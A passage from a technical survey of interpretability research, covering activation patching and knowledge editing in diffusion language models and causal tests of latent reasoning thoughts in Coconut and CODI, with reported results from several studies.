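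An autoregressive edit avoids this problem for two reasons. MEMIT already optimises each token of the new answer given the preceding ones, which the model will also have when it generates the answer. The causal mask also prevents the answer tokens from changing the state at the last subject token. In LLaDA, once the model reveals "Miami", that token can change the state at "Messi".

The correction includes such partly revealed answers in the search. Let $\delta$ be the change the edit makes at the last subject token, and let $R$ be a random set of answer slots. In outline, the new search is

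$$\delta = \arg\min_{\delta'}\; -\mathbb{E}_R\left[\sum_{i \notin R} \log P_{\delta'}\left(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_R\right)\right]$$

At each optimisation step, the procedure reveals some of the correct tokens, $t_R$, and adjusts $\delta$ so that the model predicts the others. With four-token answers, this raised success from 0.27 to 0.73 in LLaDA and from 0.34 to 0.80 in Dream. The gain was about the same whether LLaDA later revealed its tokens by confidence, at random or from left to right. On LLaDA's three-token answers, training on a fixed left-to-right order reached 0.59, compared with 0.76 for random slots.

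The corrected search for LLaDA also ran for four times as many steps as the original. As a control, Park and Jo ran the original search for equally many steps without revealing any tokens, and success on four-token answers reached only 0.39. Most of the improvement therefore came from the partly revealed answers.

Revealed tokens do not explain every failure, however. In 40.1 per cent of LLaDA's failed four-token edits, no token of the new answer was in its correct position. The model predicts the first token it reveals from the fully masked input, which is the input the edit was optimised for, so these attempts had already gone wrong before any token was revealed. Fitting four tokens with one change at the subject may be harder than fitting one.

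The key may also cause some of the remaining errors. The researchers read it while every slot was masked, so if revealing "Miami" changes the key at "Messi", the altered weights will respond less strongly. A shifting key is probably not the main problem, though, because the correction recovers most of the lost success by adjusting the value that the weights should produce, without changing the key.

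### Whether the early site depends on left-to-right training

LLaDA is the strongest evidence against the idea that the early site comes from processing text from left to right. It has an early site even though it was trained from scratch to fill in masks anywhere in a text. Every token can attend to the full subject, so the last subject token has no architectural advantage over the first.

Dream is weaker evidence because it may have inherited the site from Qwen2.5. Its training also kept an element of next-token prediction. Rulli and colleagues explain that the state at a masked position in Dream learns to predict the *following* token, whereas in LLaDA it learns to predict the masked token itself. DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m also began as autoregressive models, and LLaDA-1.5 was trained further from LLaDA. The five diffusion models therefore provide only one independent case of an early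 site that developed without autoregressive training.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give evidence that a diffusion model may inherit mechanisms from the autoregressive model it was trained from. They used a form of attribution patching to find the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each of Qwen2.5 and Dream. On the indirect-object task, which a model can solve from the preceding text, the two sets shared 19.3 per cent of their combined connections. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while removing the same number of unshared ones preserved 92.4 per cent of the original accuracy.

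The overlap was only 0.8 per cent on a planning task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The score-weighted average layer of the important connections also moved from 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to 4.8 in Dream. Diffusion training thus seems to preserve parts of the old computation where they remain useful. Recalling a fact from a prompt that ends just before the answer is more like the first task, though Kong and colleagues did not test it.

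The peak heights are also partly consistent with the left-to-right hypothesis. In all nine confidence ranges, Dream's peak was higher than LLaDA's and lower than Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Autoregressive training may concentrate recall at the last subject token without being necessary for it. The models also differ in their training data, so this ordering is only suggestive.

Distance is another possible explanation, since the last subject token is the part of the subject closest to the answer in the tracing prompts. Piskorz and colleagues found that LLaDA and Dream make the best use of examples near the masked answer, even when the question is in the middle or at the beginning of the text. They suspect that the factor $1/t$ in the training loss causes this, because it gives more weight to lightly masked texts, where nearby words are usually enough to fill a gap.

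Prompts that put the answer before the subject, such as a mask followed by "is the city where the Space Needle stands", could distinguish between these explanations. If distance matters most, the effect should move towards the first subject token. If it stays at "Needle", the reason may be the text itself, since an English name is complete only at its end, whichever direction a model processes text in.

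### Computation at positions still masked

A masked slot has no word, but the model computes a state for it at every layer, and the model can use that state when computing other positions. He et al. use the term "latent tokens" for masked slots that the model predicts but does not reveal at a given step, and whose states it can use to predict the slot it does reveal.

Their main experiment compares ordinary masked diffusion models with models they trained without this kind of exchange. In the restricted version, position $i$ can attend to position $j$ only under this condition:

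$$A_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{if } j \text{ is already revealed or } j = i, \qquad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The ordinary model solved 80.2 per cent of Sudoku puzzles and the restricted one 68.1 per cent. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, the figures were 96.9 and 71.5 per cent. In both tasks, the unknown values depend on one another, so it makes sense that states at unsolved cells would help.

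This comparison is between two models trained differently, so it does not show what the ordinary model would lose if researchers blocked those connections in it. The condition also stops revealed tokens from attending to masks, so some of the loss could come from the states at the given numbers, which can no longer reflect which cells are empty.

A second experiment varies the number of latent tokens while keeping the weights fixed. He and colleagues trained a model in which masks can attend only to masks earlier in a chosen order, then changed how many other masked cells came before the target in that order. Accuracy on Sudoku rose with the number of latent tokens. This shows that the extra masked positions help, but not what any particular one contributes. Copying the state of one unsolved cell from a different puzzle would address that question.

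More masks helped on Sudoku but hurt LLaDA's performance on the multiple-choice test. This may be because every masked Sudoku cell has a value that constrains the target, while there was nothing useful to put in the extra slots after a one-token answer.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, traced what small diffusion models compute at some masked positions. They trained models with two or three attention layers and no MLPs, and gave them two copies of a random sequence. They masked some positions in one copy, which the model could fill by finding the matching positions in the other.

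An autoregressive model can search for a match using the current token, but every mask in a diffusion model has the same embedding, so the model has to search using the mask's neighbours. In the first layer, one attention head copied information about the previous token into the masked slot, and another did the same for the next token. Heads in the second layer used this information to find the matching place and copy the missing token. In one two-layer model, removing either of these first-layer heads lowered the score for using the repetition from about 3.6 to about 1.5.

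The state at the masked position therefore first describes the surrounding words and only later indicates the missing word. A patch after the first layer would transfer information about the context, while a patch after the second could transfer the missing word itself. Zhong and colleagues saw a compatible pattern in LLaDA when they read intermediate states through the output layer. Predictions at positions still masked became more accurate with depth, and the late layers recovered many of the missing tokens.

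### What changes between denoising steps

The choice of denoising step would matter little if states barely changed from one step to the next. Zhong and colleagues compared LLaDA's final-layer states between consecutive steps while it solved ten maths problems in 64 steps each. The average cosine similarity was roughly 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

States that point in similar directions can still differ in ways that matter. Mamba's recurrent states, for example, were almost parallel even for unrelated sentences. The average also includes positions whose tokens the model has already fixed. In Park and Jo's test, revealing one correct token broke between about a third and just over half of the edits, depending on answer length.

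*CAI-DLLM* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run diffusion language models, finds that tokens stabilize at different denoising steps. It counts a token as stable when its top prediction stays the same for three steps in a row. Step 10 may therefore come after one position has stabilized but before another has.

Catruna and Radoi ran the most direct patching test of the denoising step. Their small models receive no explicit signal of how far generation has progressed, but the share of masked tokens indicates it. After the first attention layer, a simple probe could estimate that share from the state at a single position, explaining 82 to 91 per cent of its variation. Both masked and visible positions carried this information.

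They then took a lightly masked and a heavily masked version of the same text, and replaced only the part of the lightly masked version's state that tracked the masking rate with the same part from the heavily masked version. The model became less certain about the missing token. The patch reproduced about 40 per cent of the difference in uncertainty between the two versions on average, ranging from 13 to 88 per cent across six models. A random change of the same size had little effect. The researchers expected only a partial effect because they patched one position, and later layers could compute the true masking rate from the other positions.

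This complicates patches between steps in general. Copying the whole state of "Messi" from step 8 into step 2 would carry over a signal that most of the text is already complete, along with any information about football, and either could change the answer.

Blocking attention between positions raises a related difficulty in diffusion models, because the positions that attract the most attention move. In the GPT models where Geva and colleagues used this method, the connection that had to stay intact was always the one to the first token. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the position attracting the most attention in the first layer shifted from around 17 to 34 after step 14, and to 46 after step 26. Rulli and colleagues found such a position in LLaDA that was present at step 96 and gone at step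 97. They also found that blocking these positions did only minor harm, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in autoregressive models.

Kong and colleagues held the masks and the schedule constant between clean and corrupted runs, then combined the scores from all denoising steps. Holding them constant makes the runs comparable, but the combined scores cannot show at which steps a connection matters. They may also hide effects that change direction between steps, as summing over token positions can hide effects that differ in direction between positions.

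### Models that carry vectors between steps

Ordinary sampling discards hidden states between steps, but a model can also pass them on. Zhong and colleagues modified LLaDA so that the first layer of each step can attend to the final states of the previous one. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, accuracy for the instruction-trained version rose from 78.6 to 83.5 per cent with answers of up to 256 tokens. When they trained only the new connection, accuracy reached 80.1 per cent, so much of the gain may have come from retraining the rest of the model. In a model like this, a patch at one step could affect the next even if no visible token changes.

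DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, has such a connection by design. It starts from random tokens instead of masks and can revise any of them at every step. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe what it passes on besides the tokens themselves:

$$S^{t} = \text{softmax}\left(\ell^{t} / \tau_t\right) W_E$$

At each position, the model divides the scores $\ell^t$ by a temperature $\tau_t$, converts them to probabilities, and uses these to compute a weighted average of the token embeddings in $W_E$. If "8" and "9" each have a probability of 0.5, the next denoising step receives a vector halfway between their embeddings, even though the visible text shows only one token. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position did not reduce benchmark performance, so most of the useful information in these vectors seems to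 come from a few candidate tokens.

Until the length of each part of the answer is fixed, a position may not correspond to a particular word. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. At step 3, its predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two sentences, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. Every word after the answer was one position further right in the two-digit version, so each of those positions mixed predictions for two neighbouring words, and a patch there would have copied both. One step later the model settled on a single digit, 9, which it changed to the correct answer, 8, after filling in the reasoning.

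In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, worked out the following numbers, and only then replaced the digit with "Gold". Engels and colleagues infer from the order of these changes that the model needed the 3 to calculate what came next. A direct test would be to replace that digit at the step where it appears and check whether the later numbers change. Intervening at the final step would be too late, because the slot already contains "Gold".

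## Patching latent thoughts in Coconut and CODI

Coconut and CODI train language models to reason in latent thoughts instead of writing their reasoning out. A latent thought is a continuous vector that the model computes and then receives as input at a thought position, before it answers in words. These positions never hold a word, unlike the answer positions in DiffusionGemma, which also carries vectors from one denoising step to the next but eventually puts a word in each position. Researchers can patch thought positions like any others, but the resulting maps are harder to read because a label like "thought 3" identifies only a place in the sequence.

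### How a model makes a latent thought

A model that reasons in writing picks one token at a time and looks up that token's embedding to use as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which skips the choice of a token. The final-layer state itself becomes the next input:

$$\text{input}_t = \begin{cases} h_{t-1}^{(L)} & \text{at a thought position} \\ e(x_t) & \text{everywhere else} \end{cases}$$

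Here $L$ is the last layer and $e(x_t)$ is the embedding of an ordinary token. A start marker follows the question, and the final-layer state at this marker becomes thought 1. The final-layer state at thought 1 becomes thought 2, and so on until an end marker switches the model back to text. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well. Most later studies use six thoughts.

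A model writing out its reasoning has to pick one token at each step, whereas a latent thought can carry several candidates at once, as the vectors in DiffusionGemma do. Hao and colleagues think this helps on ProsQA, their set of logic puzzles, where the model must find a path through a network of statements about categories. They suggest that the model follows several paths at once in its latent thoughts and gradually drops the wrong ones, much like a breadth-first search. GPT-2 solved 97.0 per cent of the puzzles with Coconut, compared with 77.5 per cent with written reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced both figures to within a percentage point.

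Hao and colleagues leave next-token prediction undefined at thought positions because they do not intend the vector there to translate into a word. A researcher can still apply the output layer to that vector, but the model does not generate the resulting word or receive it as input.

Latent thoughts are also hard to match between prompts because they have no words attached. Thought 3 doesn't have a role, like "last subject token", that is shared across problems. Matching is especially hard when one problem needs a single calculation and another needs five, but both get six thoughts.

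### What the training asks of each thought

Coconut training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with latent thoughts, one step at a time. For a three-step solution, the model first learns to write all three steps. In the next stage, one thought replaces the first step and the model writes the other two. This continues until only thoughts and the answer remain. Some versions use several thoughts per step. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so it trains thoughts to help the model predict what comes later. As Hao and colleagues point out, the loss doesn't require a thought to be a compressed version of the step it replaced.

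CODI does this in one stage. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, have the same network act as both teacher and student. As teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer. As student, it produces six thoughts and then the answer. A third loss makes the student's internal state resemble the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|\,\text{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

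$M$ is the number of layers, and "sg" means that this term adjusts only the student's state. Shen and colleagues also leave the last written step out of the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. Between thoughts, a small two-layer network transforms the final-layer state before it becomes the next input.

This loss specifies what information the model should have by the time it answers, but not which thought should hold which part of the calculation. Any correspondence between thoughts and steps therefore has to emerge on its own.

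On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-2 small scored 19.1 per cent with no reasoning, 34.1 per cent with Coconut, 43.7 per cent with CODI and 44.1 per cent with written reasoning. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 55.6 per cent with CODI and 61.6 per cent with written reasoning.

### One patch, several changed thoughts

In an ordinary transformer, patching the final-layer state in the middle of a prompt cannot affect the answer, because there is no higher layer in which another position could attend to it. In Coconut, the final-layer state of each thought is the input to the next, so patching thought 2 also changes thoughts 3 to 6, and the model can attend to all of them when it answers.

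Suppose three thoughts are single numbers, each double the one before, and the answer depends only on the last. The clean run gives 5, 10, 20 and the corrupted run gives 3, 6, 12. If a researcher copies the clean 5 into the corrupted run and lets the model recompute the later thoughts, they become 10 and 20, and the answer recovers completely. If the researcher copies in the 5 but holds the later thoughts at their corrupted values, the thoughts are 5, 6, 12 and the answer does not recover.

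Both experiments are reasonable, but a bright cell at thought 1 means something different in each. Letting the model generate the later thoughts after the patch measures all of the patched thought's effects, while holding the later thoughts fixed measures only its direct effect. The first kind of patch resembles restoring Mamba's recurrent state, since that also restores whatever the model later computes from the state.

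### A problem with a known middle step

To check whether thoughts hold the steps of a calculation, it helps to know what the steps are. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained CODI on arithmetic modulo 50, where only the remainder after division by 50 counts. The model was tiny, with three layers and two attention heads in each. In the shortest version of the task that needs a middle step, it receives three numbers and computes

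$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 4, 6 and 3, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 25 and the answer $s_3$ is 76, which becomes 26.

Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value $s_2$ at all six thoughts. When they applied the output layer to the states there, $s_2$ received an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each thought. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. These readings alone would suggest that all six thoughts matter about equally.

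Patching gave different results. Liang and Pan corrupted a prompt by doubling one input, such as the 6 in the example, which gives $s_2 = 49$ and an answer of 48. They then restored clean states one site at a time and measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered. With the second input corrupted, restoring the state at the start marker recovered 100 per cent at the best layer. Restoring thought 1 recovered about 80 per cent, restoring thought 2 recovered about 70 per cent in the earlier layers, and restoring the later thoughts recovered nothing.

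When the last input, $x_3$, was corrupted, restoring any of the six thoughts recovered nothing, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered everything. Several attention heads at the answer position also attended strongly to $x_3$. The model therefore computes $s_2$ in or just before its thoughts, reads $x_3$ directly from the prompt, and combines the two when it answers.

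### Why later thoughts can be readable but not restorable

Another experiment by Liang and Pan is evidence against one explanation for the zeros, that the later thoughts keep a copy of $s_2$ that the model never uses. They blocked the answer position from attending to the start marker, all six thoughts and the end marker, which cut accuracy on problems the model had solved from 100 to 3.8 per cent. Then they reopened one position at a time.

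| Position | Accuracy restored by a clean patch | Accuracy when the answer position can read only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 100% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | about 80% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | about 70% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | 0% | 94% |
| Thought 4 | 0% | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 0% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

Patching the start marker restores everything, but the marker is nearly useless as the only source of information. Its effect must therefore pass through the thoughts, which the model recomputes after the patch. By contrast, a patch at thought 3 or 4 recovers nothing, yet either thought can supply almost all the information the model needs.

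Competition between copies would explain this. Restoring one copy is enough only if the corrupted copies contribute nothing, but here they contribute a wrong number. Restoring thought 3 leaves thoughts 1 and 2 holding 49 instead of 25, and the model can still read them. Restoring thought 1 can correct all the later thoughts, so few wrong copies remain. Blocking attention removes all the competing copies. Liang and Pan do not test this explanation directly, but patching thoughts 3 to 6 together would.

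They did run a related test with pairs of problems that share $x_3$ but differ in $s_2$. Copying a state from problem B into problem A changed the prediction to B's answer in 90.1 per cent of cases at the start marker, 80.1 per cent at thought 1 and 71.5 per cent at thought 2. At thought 3 the swap still affected about half of the predictions, but at thought 5 it produced B's answer in only 0.5 per cent of cases. The decline is more gradual than in the patching results, which is also consistent with the idea that early copies outweigh later ones.

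In normal runs, thoughts 3 and 4 hold information that the model can use, but they cannot override the thoughts before them. "Decodable but not causally used" is therefore too simple a description of them. It fits thought 6 better, since that thought gives only 28 per cent accuracy by itself, although a probe can read $s_2$ there almost perfectly.

### Longer problems lose the step-by-step trace

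Problems with four inputs have two intermediate values, and both were readable in most training runs. The earlier one appeared in the first thoughts and the later one near the end marker. With five or more inputs, even with 32, Liang and Pan usually found only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. Neither giving the model up to 20 thoughts nor adding layers produced a longer trace.

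They explain this with a property of the arithmetic. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50 gives 0 if the previous value was even and 25 if it was odd, so everything else about that value is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose some information. All three of the last multipliers preserve all the information only about 7 per cent of the time, so a model can often do well by tracking the last few steps and a rough summary of what came before.

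A prime modulus removes this shortcut, because no multiplier loses information. CODI then did badly, and no intermediate value was readable in its thoughts. The table shows accuracy averaged over problems of all lengths up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Written reasoning | CODI | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
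| 48 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

The low score at modulus 46 also fits the explanation. Nearly all the multipliers that lose information at that modulus merge values only in pairs, so more of the earlier computation still affects the answer. Prime moduli may also be harder to learn, since even written reasoning reached only 28.7 per cent at 43. To rule out an effect specific to primes, Liang and Pan built a task from arbitrary lookup tables. When every table preserved all distinctions between values, the trace again disappeared on long problems.

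In a position map, the number of thoughts is therefore weak evidence of the number of steps. A model that uses six thoughts on a seven-step problem may represent only the last step or two, at positions that depend on the training run.

### Zeroing one thought at a time

Real maths problems have no such exact list of internal values, but a researcher can still damage a thought and see whether the answer changes. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one thought with a vector of zeros, let the model recompute all later thoughts, and counted how often the answer changed:

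$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{\text{answers that change when thought } t \text{ is zero}}{\text{all answers}}$$

The experiments used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B, all with six thoughts. On GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the rate was mostly below 10 per cent. Larger models changed fewer answers, and Coconut generally changed more than CODI. The most sensitive thought was often in the middle of the sequence.

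A vector of zeros does not occur in the model's normal use, so some flips could come from the unusual input. Li and colleagues therefore also tried average thoughts and several kinds of noise on one CODI model. The overall flip rates varied, but the same thoughts remained the most sensitive. The flip rate also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that accuracy fell by 20 points.

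In another test, they stopped the reasoning early and made the model answer. On CommonsenseQA, the first few thoughts were enough for most of the questions the model ever answered correctly. On GSM8K, the share of these questions solved often kept rising up to thought 6. They counted a question as solved from the first time the model answered it correctly, even if it later changed its answer. On a question with five options, a model that merely varies its answer from thought to thought has several chances to be right, so this method probably makes early thoughts look somewhat more complete than they are.

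### Influence that skips steps

Li and colleagues also asked how damage to one thought spreads to the others. They zeroed thought $t$, stopped at a later thought $s$, and measured how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens had shifted:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average } \text{KL}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t\text{ zeroed}}\right)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. For comparison, the researchers divided written solutions into up to six steps and intervened on the state at the end of each step.

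In written reasoning, the influence nearly formed a chain. At least 60 per cent of it was between neighbouring steps, compared with a third if it were spread evenly over all 15 pairs of steps. Latent thoughts had much less influence on their neighbours and more on distant thoughts. In Coconut, the strongest link from an early thought often went directly to the last one.

The information behind a link from thought 1 to thought 6 may have passed through the thoughts between them, because the model recomputed those thoughts after the intervention and the measured effect includes every route. For example, thought 1 might hold a number that thoughts 2 to 5 carry along and only thought 6 uses to compute the answer. Changing thought 1 would then have little effect on the answer if the model stopped at thought 2 and a large effect if it stopped at thought 6, so the graph would show a link that skips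 the thoughts between. Holding thoughts 2 to 5 at their normal values while changing thought 1 would test for a direct route.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. A final-layer state in a written solution can affect later steps only through the next token the model writes, whereas Coconut passes the entire vector to the next step. Some of the chain-like structure may come from this single-token bottleneck rather than from how the model organises its reasoning.

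### The same patterns without the feedback loop

Readable intermediate values would be better evidence for latent reasoning if they appeared only in models that feed thoughts back. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small models to test this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. One control had the same training stages and number of extra positions as Coconut, but each extra position received a learned token that was the same for every question. Another control kept Coconut's feedback but sometimes mixed in examples from other training stages.

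They first repeated the experiment behind the breadth-first-search account. After each thought, they made the model continue with the word "Every" and measured the probabilities of the categories it could name next. In Coconut, the probability of a category on the right path rose with each thought and the alternatives faded, as Hao and colleagues had reported. The same happened in the control without feedback. The control with mixed stages had feedback but showed the reverse, with probabilities that started high and then fell. So in this experiment, the pattern follows the training schedule more closely than the feedback loop.

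The second experiment concerned arithmetic. Shen and colleagues had applied the output layer to CODI's thoughts and found numbers from the written solution. Aswal and colleagues also found such numbers, but found even more in the control without feedback. GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning also produced some when the researchers gave it extra positions it had never seen in training. In every model, the correspondence between thoughts and steps with the same number fell sharply as the solution went on, so thought 3 was a poor guide to the third step.

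Liang and Pan saw something similar in a three-layer transformer trained only on answers, with no latent thoughts. Each intermediate value became readable at the position of the next input number, although this did not happen in a five-layer model. A readable value shows that the network has computed it, but the network may have done so without using the latent thoughts.

### Removing all thoughts

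Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time, so the model went directly from the question to the answer. "Graph" refers to the ProsQA puzzles and "arithmetic" to GSM8K.

| Model | Graph | Graph, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
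| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut does not need its thoughts for the graph puzzles, the task on which it had looked most impressive, but it loses most of its arithmetic accuracy without them. Oddly, the mixed-stage model improves without thoughts, perhaps because it writes out the steps instead. Its training kept returning to other stages, which may have included fully written solutions. Its 39.1 per cent accuracy is close to the 41.9 per cent of a model trained on written reasoning.

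Removing the latent thoughts also removes positions at which the model can compute, so a drop in accuracy does not show that the content of the thoughts matters. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.2 1B, the arithmetic accuracy of the control without feedback fell from 26.8 to 3.9 per cent. The control's extra positions receive the same input for every question, so the drop must come from losing what the model computes there, or from the unfamiliar format.

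### Restoring one thought or all of them

Patching comes closer to testing the content because it leaves every position in place. Aswal and colleagues corrupted each run by using another question with a different answer, then restored clean states from the original. They scored a patch by how far it moved the output back towards the clean run:

$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patch}})}{\text{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corr}})}$$

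If the corrupted output is 2.0 away from the clean one and the patched output is 0.5 away, the indirect effect is 0.75. A negative value means the patch made the output less like the clean one.

On the graph puzzles, restoring the prompt positions had a strong effect, but restoring thoughts had almost none, whether one at a time or all together, so the models evidently got the answer from the question. On arithmetic, restoring a single thought had a small effect. In Coconut, the mixed-stage model and CODI, restoring all the thoughts together worked better than any other patch, even though the prompt still contained the wrong question. Patching only one thought at a time would have missed most of this effect.

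These results do not contradict the flips that Li and colleagues got from zeroing single thoughts, since an answer may need several thoughts together.

In the larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, restoring all thoughts still recovered much of CODI's arithmetic but did almost nothing for Coconut. Yet removing Coconut's thoughts cut accuracy from 33.2 to 12.1 per cent. The model seems to depend on the thought positions but to get most of the information specific to the question from elsewhere. Patching the answer position in the later layers restored the output, as it usually does.

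### Where in the vector the influence lies

A thought in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers, and most changes to it may not matter. For each thought, Aswal and colleagues calculated how the model's error would respond to small changes in every direction, then kept the directions that accounted for 95 per cent of this sensitivity. They split the thought $h$ into the part along those directions, $h_B$, and the remainder, and rescaled only the first:

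$$h' = (h - h_B) + \alpha h_B$$

For a thought (3, 4) with a single sensitive direction (1, 0), setting $\alpha = 0$ gives (0, 4) and $\alpha = 2$ gives (6, 4).

Removing the sensitive part lowered arithmetic accuracy in all the models, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. So in arithmetic, much of the influence is concentrated in part of the vector, even though it is spread across thought positions. A map with one cell per thought does not show either of these facts.

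On the graph puzzles, removing the sensitive part left accuracy intact. Amplifying it, by up to 100 times its original size, changed answers far more often than amplifying random directions, both in Coconut and in the control without feedback. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, and that unused thoughts are not simply cut off from the output. The removal result seems more relevant to what the model normally does, because an extreme input can push a network towards a different answer through a connection it hardly uses otherwise.

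They also tried to predict each thought from the ones before it. On the graph puzzles in GPT-2, copying the previous thought worked about as well as any fitted formula for Coconut, CODI and the control without feedback. If thoughts 3 and 4 are nearly the same vector, there is little point in asking which one holds the information. In arithmetic, Coconut's and CODI's thoughts changed from step to step in GPT-2, but in Llama, Coconut's thoughts stayed almost constant in arithmetic too.

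### Placeholders or causal hubs

Zhang and colleagues argued in December 2025 that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders that carry little reasoning. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each to use five thoughts, then swapped the thoughts between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also swapped written reasoning the same way.

| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
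|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

Patching in latent thoughts from a different question barely changed Coconut's accuracy, although it changed between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers, so some wrong answers must have become right. Written reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy far more.

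They also tried to change how the models responded to harmful instructions by altering thoughts along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This worked in at most 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 and 57.9 per cent for written reasoning in the two Llama models. In Qwen, the rates were much closer, at 9.6 per cent for latent thoughts and 11.9 per cent for written reasoning, so this experiment supports the contrast less consistently than the swaps do.

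The evidence for a further claim, that Coconut encourages shortcuts, is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on exam questions in which 75 per cent of the correct answers were option C. About 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with about 30 per cent after training on balanced data. Both models used Coconut, so the comparison shows that biased training data biases the answers, but not that latent thoughts make the bias worse.

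In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and describe early thoughts as "causal hubs" that steer the answer. A linear map could predict the state at the end of a written step from the corresponding thoughts, and small edits to an early thought changed many answers.

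| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer-supporting state | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Insert all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hub. Keeping the first thought lowered that figure by only 2 percentage points. The targeted edits changed more than twice as many answers as removing all the thoughts did. They show that editing an early thought is an effective way to change the model's answers, but an edit can create an influence that the original thought did not have, which is also a problem for locate-then-edit methods.

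Chang and colleagues interpret the transplant more favourably. Inserting another problem's thoughts moved the output towards that problem's answer in 48.3 per cent of cases, compared with 30.0 per cent for written reasoning. But the shift was rarely large enough to change the answer. They also used their edits to improve the models without retraining, raising accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points across the tests. The largest gain is equivalent to about 24 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

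The two papers differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Swapping latent thoughts changed 8 to 23 per cent of answers in one, while removing or transplanting them changed 2.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other. In both, written reasoning influenced the answer much more. Strong evidence that latent thoughts carry information the model needs comes mainly from smaller models doing arithmetic.

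### How task and training could explain the difference

Arithmetic requires a model to produce numbers that are not in the question. An exam question mostly tests knowledge the model already has, and a ProsQA puzzle states every link in the prompt. A model can answer both without its latent thoughts, and the experiments suggest that it often does. Li and colleagues found the same difference between GSM8K and CommonsenseQA using one procedure on the same base models, so the choice of intervention is less likely to explain it.

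Training probably also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained the models for their swapping experiment on ProntoQA, another set of artificial logic puzzles, and then tested them on exam questions. This gave them no particular training in putting useful information about history or medicine into their thoughts. A fairer test of the placeholder claim would swap thoughts between problems of the kind the model was trained to solve.

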